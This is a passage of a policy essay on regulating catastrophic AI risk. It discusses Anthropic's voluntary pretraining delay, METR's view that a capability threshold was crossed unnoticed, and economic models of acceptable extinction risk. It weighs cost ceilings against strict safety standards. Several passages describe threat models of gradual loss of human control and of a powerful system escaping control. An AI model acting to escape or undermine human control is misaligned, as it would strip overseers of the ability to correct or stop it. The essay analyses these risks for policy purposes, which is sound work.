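Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. This is a competitor clause for a country, and it is much stricter than the companies' versions because the country has to stop and try to reach an agreement before it can use a rival's behaviour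 as a reason to continue.

### A six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, for the sake of safety. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend, and security means protecting the model from theft. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

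METR, a research organisation that had access to private company data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

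If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic recognised the threshold about four months late. A limit that depends on detecting a capability gives little protection during such a delay. Acting on expected capabilities, as Anthropic did in November, is a sensible way to allow for late detection, although outsiders may find a forecast harder to check than a test result.

Amodei described the delay as voluntary, and the appendix to Anthropic's policy probably didn't require it, since rivals were so close. In effect, the company set itself a new release condition. Amodei said it could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Constantin reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against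 misuse, and that it is moving more than 100 people to safety work, including some of its most senior capabilities staff. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it also won't use that model for research to improve later ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that it will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because the company's research continues during the delay, so the postponed training run can use what researchers learn in that time.

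| Measure | Projected median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

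These projections are very uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. They also measure only how much later the dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could be worth far more than three days if it stopped someone from stealing the model. A longer delay would be worth little if nobody used it to make the model safer.

The episode shows that a leading company will make a moderate sacrifice for safety when no law requires it. It is much weaker evidence of how large a sacrifice the company would make, because six weeks may not have been long enough for it to lose its position. Extending the delay in January, if a rival were about to overtake Anthropic, would be better evidence.

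## Does a bounded rule suit catastrophic AI outcomes better than a strict one?

Nobody seems to have applied the safe minimum standard to AI by name, so anyone making the argument has to draw on writing about conservation, economic models of extinction risk and studies of AI catastrophes. In the closest precedent, *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) studied biofuel companies that acquired farmland in Tanzania and argued that governments should extend Bishop's rule from ecological harms to social ones. Under this extended rule, a policy likely to cause irreversible social harm should not go ahead unless the society that would suffer the harm judges the cost of stopping the policy unacceptably large.

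Pols and Romijn attach two conditions that matter for AI. The thing to protect must behave like a renewable resource with a critical zone, as a cultural institution might if it needs steady effort to survive. People must also be able to foresee the harm with relative certainty. Where uncertainty is fundamental, they suggest the precautionary principle may apply instead.

AI extinction risk does not meet the second condition. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, find no scientific consensus on its probability, and they base their case for an international duty to regulate AI on the precautionary principle. But that principle doesn't determine how much to give up to avoid the risk, and Bishop meant his rule for uncertain losses. People could be almost sure that drilling would kill off the condor but didn't know what the species was worth, whereas hardly anyone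 doubts that human extinction would be an enormous loss, and the uncertainty is whether AI will cause it. A society can decide how much it is willing to sacrifice in either situation.

### Would the standard cost little?

Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the safe minimum standard to cost little if the threat came from human activity and people acted before the situation was desperate. The threat from AI meets the first condition, but the cost depends on what the standard requires. Testing models, guarding them against theft and accepting short delays are modest sacrifices, and Anthropic accepted a six-week delay that no law required. Forgoing superintelligence altogether could cost more than any conservation measure has.

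AI's benefits are also hard to separate from its danger. In the condor's case, the oil under the nests would still have been there later, and Americans could buy oil elsewhere. But Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same circumstances where it could raise living standards most. A system that can design medicines could probably also design pathogens. In the insurance and lottery games, the development threatened a plant that might cure a disease, whereas superintelligence could be both the threatening development and the cure.

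### Is there a safe region?

The best economic argument for the standard, Margolis and Nævdal's model, supports stopping at a known threshold between safety and danger. No such threshold is known for AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare what AI systems can do with people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. They conclude that this comparison gives no universal safety threshold, because there is no agreed measure of either. Even a fairly limited system can be hard to control if it is used everywhere or connected to important decisions.

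Companies' own thresholds have similar problems. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identifies six critical difficulties in measuring what these frameworks are supposed to limit. Such difficulties can let a model cross a threshold unnoticed. METR suspected that Anthropic's models had crossed one months before the company recognised it.

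The standard fits the gradual loss of human control better. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might hand more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. The danger is losing the ability to overrule the systems, replace them and change the arrangement, not delegation itself. Suppose a country's electricity grid depends on AI, and the engineers who could run it without AI retire one by one. These engineers resemble a breeding stock, because below some number the loss of control would be economically irreversible in Ciriacy-Wantrup's sense.

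A government could stay out of that critical zone through measures such as training enough engineers and regularly running the grid without AI. These would cost far less than a ban, and inspectors could check them. A single powerful system that escapes human control is a harder case, because no stock visibly declines beforehand. Staying safe would require that nobody build a certain class of systems, and that class would have to include a wide safety margin because nobody knows where the danger starts.

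### Would the loss be irreversible?

Extinction is clearly an existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki also include the collapse of civilisation with no prospect of recovery and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, though some or all people could survive either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates such existential risks from catastrophic ones, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery.

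Pols and Romijn call a harmful change irreversible for a person or group if it lasts at least their lifetime, they can't undo it, and it destroys something they have reason to consider irreplaceable. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed 800 million people would be irreversible for the victims and their families, although humanity might recover.

They add that irreversibility only counts against a change if leaving things alone would avoid the loss. If the last tigers are about to eat the last antelopes, one species will disappear whatever anyone does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) similarly compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

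The comparison with surgery is fair for each patient but less convincing for humanity, because extinction, unlike individual deaths, however many, would leave no one to carry on. How much weight to give that difference is one of the main disputes about the losses precaution would cause.

### How much risk would an economist accept?

Jones imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a chance δ of human extinction. The society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the danger, which happens when

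δ × v = g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Jones sets g at 10 percent. If δ is 2 percent, the expected loss from the risk is 12 percent of a year's consumption and the growth is worth 10 percent, so the society should never switch the AI on. If δ is 1 percent, it should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

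How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures both risk aversion and how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the total risk of extinction to 33 percent. If γ is 2, the society stops after 4.5 years with a total risk of 4 percent, and if γ is 3, it accepts only 2 percent. Jones stresses that he made up the two values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

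His second model needs no value for δ. The society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. In two of the columns below, AI also lowers the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| Risk aversion, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
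|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, consumption can raise welfare only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they are the same kind of benefit as survival.

The effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI also lowers the death rate. When Jones cuts the discount rate sharply, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls to 3.1 percent at γ = 2 and 0.9 percent at γ = 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer. That result assumes that a society without AI would never find another way to reduce its death rate, which seems very unlikely over thousands of years.

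Other economists reach more cautious conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that in some cases a person weighing these outcomes would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

The models' answers range too widely, from about 2 to 95 percent, to set a cost ceiling, but the models can help decide which costs an escape clause should consider. Unless γ is close to 1, faster growth is a poor reason to risk extinction, but saving lives might be a good one. A government could therefore write a clause that considers only health and safety, not lost income, much as the EU's Habitats Directive does for its most endangered species.

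### What does a delay cost?

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

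(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

But few people have to choose between now and never, and Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The initial risk is p₀, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting isn't worthwhile. The formula gives these delays:

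| Initial risk | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if research is very slow, and it need not last long if research is very fast. The formula also allows a launch while the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a planner who waits will launch once the chance of killing everyone is about 19 percent, whether it started at 20, 50 or 80 percent. Another year of waiting would then reduce the risk by only about two percentage points, which is too little to make up for the people who would die during that year.

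Bostrom's later models allow for discounting, a better quality of life and risk aversion, which change the delays but not the overall pattern. He also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. He therefore advises moving quickly towards that point and then being prepared to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before full deployment.

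These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the best timing all things considered also depends on important factors he left out. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he apparently added that he would not argue that this perspective is the correct one. On a view that also counts future generations, a delay still leads to deaths, but extinction would be a far greater loss.

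Medical progress could change the answer even for people alive today. Bostrom accepts that if they could expect ageing to slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for it.

### The case for a cost ceiling

A government that gave strict priority to avoiding an AI catastrophe would never launch superintelligence, because another year of research would always make it slightly safer. It would ignore the people who died while it waited, and it would be paralyzed whenever every option carried some risk. A bounded rule lets the government count those deaths without accepting Bostrom's 19 percent. For example, it could require developers to meet a demanding safety standard and reconsider the standard only if the delay became unacceptably long.

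People with different moral views could also accept such a rule. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes. The case therefore doesn't depend on the longtermist argument that the huge number of possible future people makes preventing extinction overwhelmingly important. They object that the longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which democratic governments can't adopt as policy.

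A speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May describes economists' standard tools as well suited to marginal changes and risks that people can price, but less suited to unlikely events of enormous scale. Under a bounded rule, analysts use those tools to estimate the sacrifice, which they can measure at least roughly, and don't need to put a price on extinction.

Defenders of a strict rule can answer that a ban need not rank every small risk. The Future of Life Institute's proposal forbids one class of systems and leaves developers free to build anything else. The government only has to decide whether a project belongs to that class, so the rule doesn't paralyse it. A clear line may also be easier to enforce than a negotiable cost limit, since the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments mostly cooperated when they knew where the threshold was.

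This is a good defence of bans, but it changes what has priority. A government that enforces such a ban puts obeying the ban ahead of other aims, and it still has to decide how much risk to accept from everything the ban permits. It also has to decide where the ban stops applying. A ban with no exceptions would forbid superintelligence even if it became the best hope of stopping a deadly pandemic.

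### How could the clause fail?

The most promising systems would be the most likely to exceed a fixed ceiling on forgone benefits, and they may also be the most dangerous. Suppose three systems are worth 30, 60 and 300, and their chances of causing a catastrophe are 0.2, 1 and 10 percent. If the ceiling were 50 and the standard allowed at most a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the government would stop the first system but reopen the decision on the other two, so the standard would take priority only for the least dangerous system.

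A limit on delay would work better than a limit on forgone value, because the limit would not be reached sooner when the promised benefit was larger. For example, the government could require developers to wait up to three years, however valuable the system was. But it would then have to decide what to do if the system was still unsafe after three years.

Rivalry can also make almost any cost look intolerable. Grey and Segerie include races between developers among the pressures that make every AI risk worse. A company that delays a model may lose customers, and its managers may sincerely think that losing them would ruin it. But Bishop's test concerns the cost to society, which loses much less than the company does if the customers buy a similar model from a competitor. An escape clause should not count lost market share unless the competitor's model is more dangerous.

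Countries can make the same argument about losing to each other, and it is harder to dismiss because no shared government can compensate the loser. Each country would give up less by slowing down if they agreed to do it together. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their main data centres were idle. The rule could require countries to test whether such an agreement is possible before they use the clause.

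Another danger is that the people who decide whether to launch superintelligence may be the ones who gain from it. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept an even higher risk. Bostrom observes that old, ill or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people. Those who launch superintelligence may also expect profit and glory.

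The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows that managers with the final say can override a safety warning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts how engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. Their managers first recommended a delay, then overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, while engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Price argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be for people to take it seriously.

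The remedy is to keep the decision away from developers and from officials whose main task is to win a race. The 2026 Gulf exemption shows how little protection remains when one such official's finding is enough to grant an exemption. Pols and Romijn would leave the judgement to the society that would suffer the harm. Extinction would harm everyone, so no company or country has a good claim to decide alone. No world body can speak for everyone, so the best substitute is probably for several governments to decide together.

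Small exceptions would also add up. If a government opened the clause 20 times, and each time accepted an independent 1 percent chance of extinction, the total risk would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

After 69 such exceptions, extinction would be more likely than not. Each decision might look reasonable, and surviving the first 10 would be weak evidence that the next was safe.

The risks may not be independent. If all 20 systems relied on the same training method and the only danger was that the method didn't work, the total risk could be as low as 1 percent. It could be higher than 18 percent if each system made the next one more dangerous. A government could set one limit on the total risk from all exceptions. To keep the risk from 20 independent exceptions below 1 percent, each could carry no more than about 0.05 percent.

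A strict rule avoids this arithmetic only if people keep to it. Congress relaxed the Endangered Species Act soon after the ruling in *TVA v. Hill*, and officials under pressure may decide that a dangerous project isn't dangerous. Supporters of a bounded rule can argue that open exceptions limited by a budget are safer than hidden ones. Opponents can reply that an official who wants a project approved will understate its share of the budget too. That reply seems right, so the clause would need independent estimates of risk as well as independent judges of cost.

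### What if only a comparable catastrophe could open the clause?

For extinction and permanent loss of human control, a different exception clause might work better. It would let a government set the standard aside only to prevent another catastrophe of the same kind, and never to avoid a financial cost, however large. For instance, the exception could apply if AI was needed to stop an engineered pandemic that could end civilisation.

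The philosopher John Rawls gave liberty similar protection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his view, a just society may not trade basic liberties for higher incomes, but it may restrict liberty for the sake of liberty. For example, it may conscript soldiers if it has no other way to defend its freedom.

Suppose the standard allows a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a government must either deploy a new system that would help prevent pandemics or wait. The table shows two cases for waiting, one where pandemics are a moderate danger without the system and one where they are a severe danger.

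| Option | AI catastrophe | Comparable pandemic | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Wait, moderate pandemic danger | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Wait, severe pandemic danger | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The exception clause applies only if the danger from pandemics is severe enough to make waiting the more dangerous choice. If the danger is moderate, the clause does not apply, even if the system would also earn trillions of dollars.

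This comparison is simpler than Bishop's in one respect. The possible loss is about the same on both sides, so nobody has to put a price on human extinction. The government still has to judge which risk is larger, and that may be very hard under Knightian uncertainty.

The clause comes close to restoring strict priority. No ordinary sacrifice can justify a project whose risk exceeds the standard, so the cost ceiling is in effect infinite. Among projects that meet the standard, however, the government can choose on ordinary grounds such as income and health. Pure strict priority would instead require it to keep reducing the risk indefinitely, even below 0.1 percent.

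If no option met the standard, the government would have to choose the option with the lowest total risk, so the paralysis could return. Allowing a small amount of slack, as in the planning method of Wray and colleagues, would prevent this.

Rawls had to make similar adjustments. He first called for the most extensive system of equal liberties. After the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised this in 1973, Rawls called instead for a fully adequate system, which doesn't demand endless improvement. He also thought liberty gained its full priority only once a society was prosperous enough for people to exercise their freedoms effectively. By analogy, people who are starving or dying might reasonably object to a clause that ignored every benefit except preventing extinction.

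Defenders of an ordinary ceiling can add that very few people would think the standard worth keeping if it would hold billions of people in poverty for a century and only reduce the risk from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Survival is necessary for every other good, but that doesn't make a tiny improvement in the odds of survival worth every possible sacrifice.

The best reply is that such a choice is unlikely, since a narrow standard would leave most useful AI available, and a delay would postpone benefits without destroying them. Extreme poverty could also cause wars or a collapse, which would count under the clause. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the period when people can build dangerous technologies but can't yet afford enough protection. These points make such a choice rarer, but if it did arise,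 the clause would probably lead to the wrong decision.

Much depends on what counts as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Ordinary causes will kill nearly everyone now alive over the next century or so, and if that counted, the clause would always apply. Jones's models treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different. The clause makes sense only for people who feel that difference, because it gives special protection to humanity's future as well as to the people alive now.

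Tyranny is a more difficult case. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove as an existential outcome. That seems right, but it would let each country argue that it must ignore the standard because a rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny. This is the competitor clause again, with much higher stakes. Before accepting the argument, independent judges should ask for evidence that the rival is close, that its rule would be permanent, and that breaking the standard would reduce the total danger. They should also ask whether the two countries have tried to agree on a pause.

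The clause should apply the same test to the dangers of precaution. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, or that a national security exemption could move AI work into secret military programmes. If a particular pause was likely to cause a permanent loss of freedom, that would be a good reason to change it, but a vague fear that regulation might eventually lead there would not be enough to invoke the clause.

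If the standard is fixed and "comparable" is defined narrowly, this clause seems to suit extinction and permanent loss of control better than an ordinary ceiling does. A developer can always promise larger profits or faster growth, but it can't as easily show that its system would prevent another catastrophe of the same kind.

### Catastrophes that people could recover from

An ordinary cost ceiling is easier to defend for disasters that people can recover from. Suppose releasing a model without further safeguards would add one percentage point to the chance of a $200 billion cyberattack, for an added expected harm of $2 billion. Under a rule like Britain's gross disproportion test, with a ratio of 3, the company would have to spend up to $6 billion to prevent that added harm. Regulators could improve such estimates as they learned from smaller incidents, which nobody can do after extinction.

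The ceiling should still be very high for the worst of these disasters. Grey and Segerie's catastrophic category includes events that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and these are "recoverable" only for the survivors. It would be wrong to weigh those deaths against a few months of a company's profits. But a government might reasonably accept a very small risk of such a disaster if the same system was likely to save more lives than it endangered.

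People can't always tell in advance whether a disaster will be recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an initial failure could spread, defeat attempts to stop it and then destroy people's capacity to recover. The same cyberattack might cause a month of blackouts in a country with working backups and a lasting collapse in one without them. Uncertain cases should therefore come under the stricter clause until someone can show that recovery is likely.

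Governments can also make recovery more likely. Pols and Romijn advise policymakers to change a harmful policy so that it does no harm or, if that is impossible, so that people can reverse the harm. For AI, this could mean storing food and medicine, keeping essential services able to run without AI, and making sure people can restore those services after an attack. These preparations would cost far less than giving up advanced AI, and they would also help in other disasters. They would do little against a system that could defeat every attempt at recovery, so the stricter clause would still have to cover such systems.
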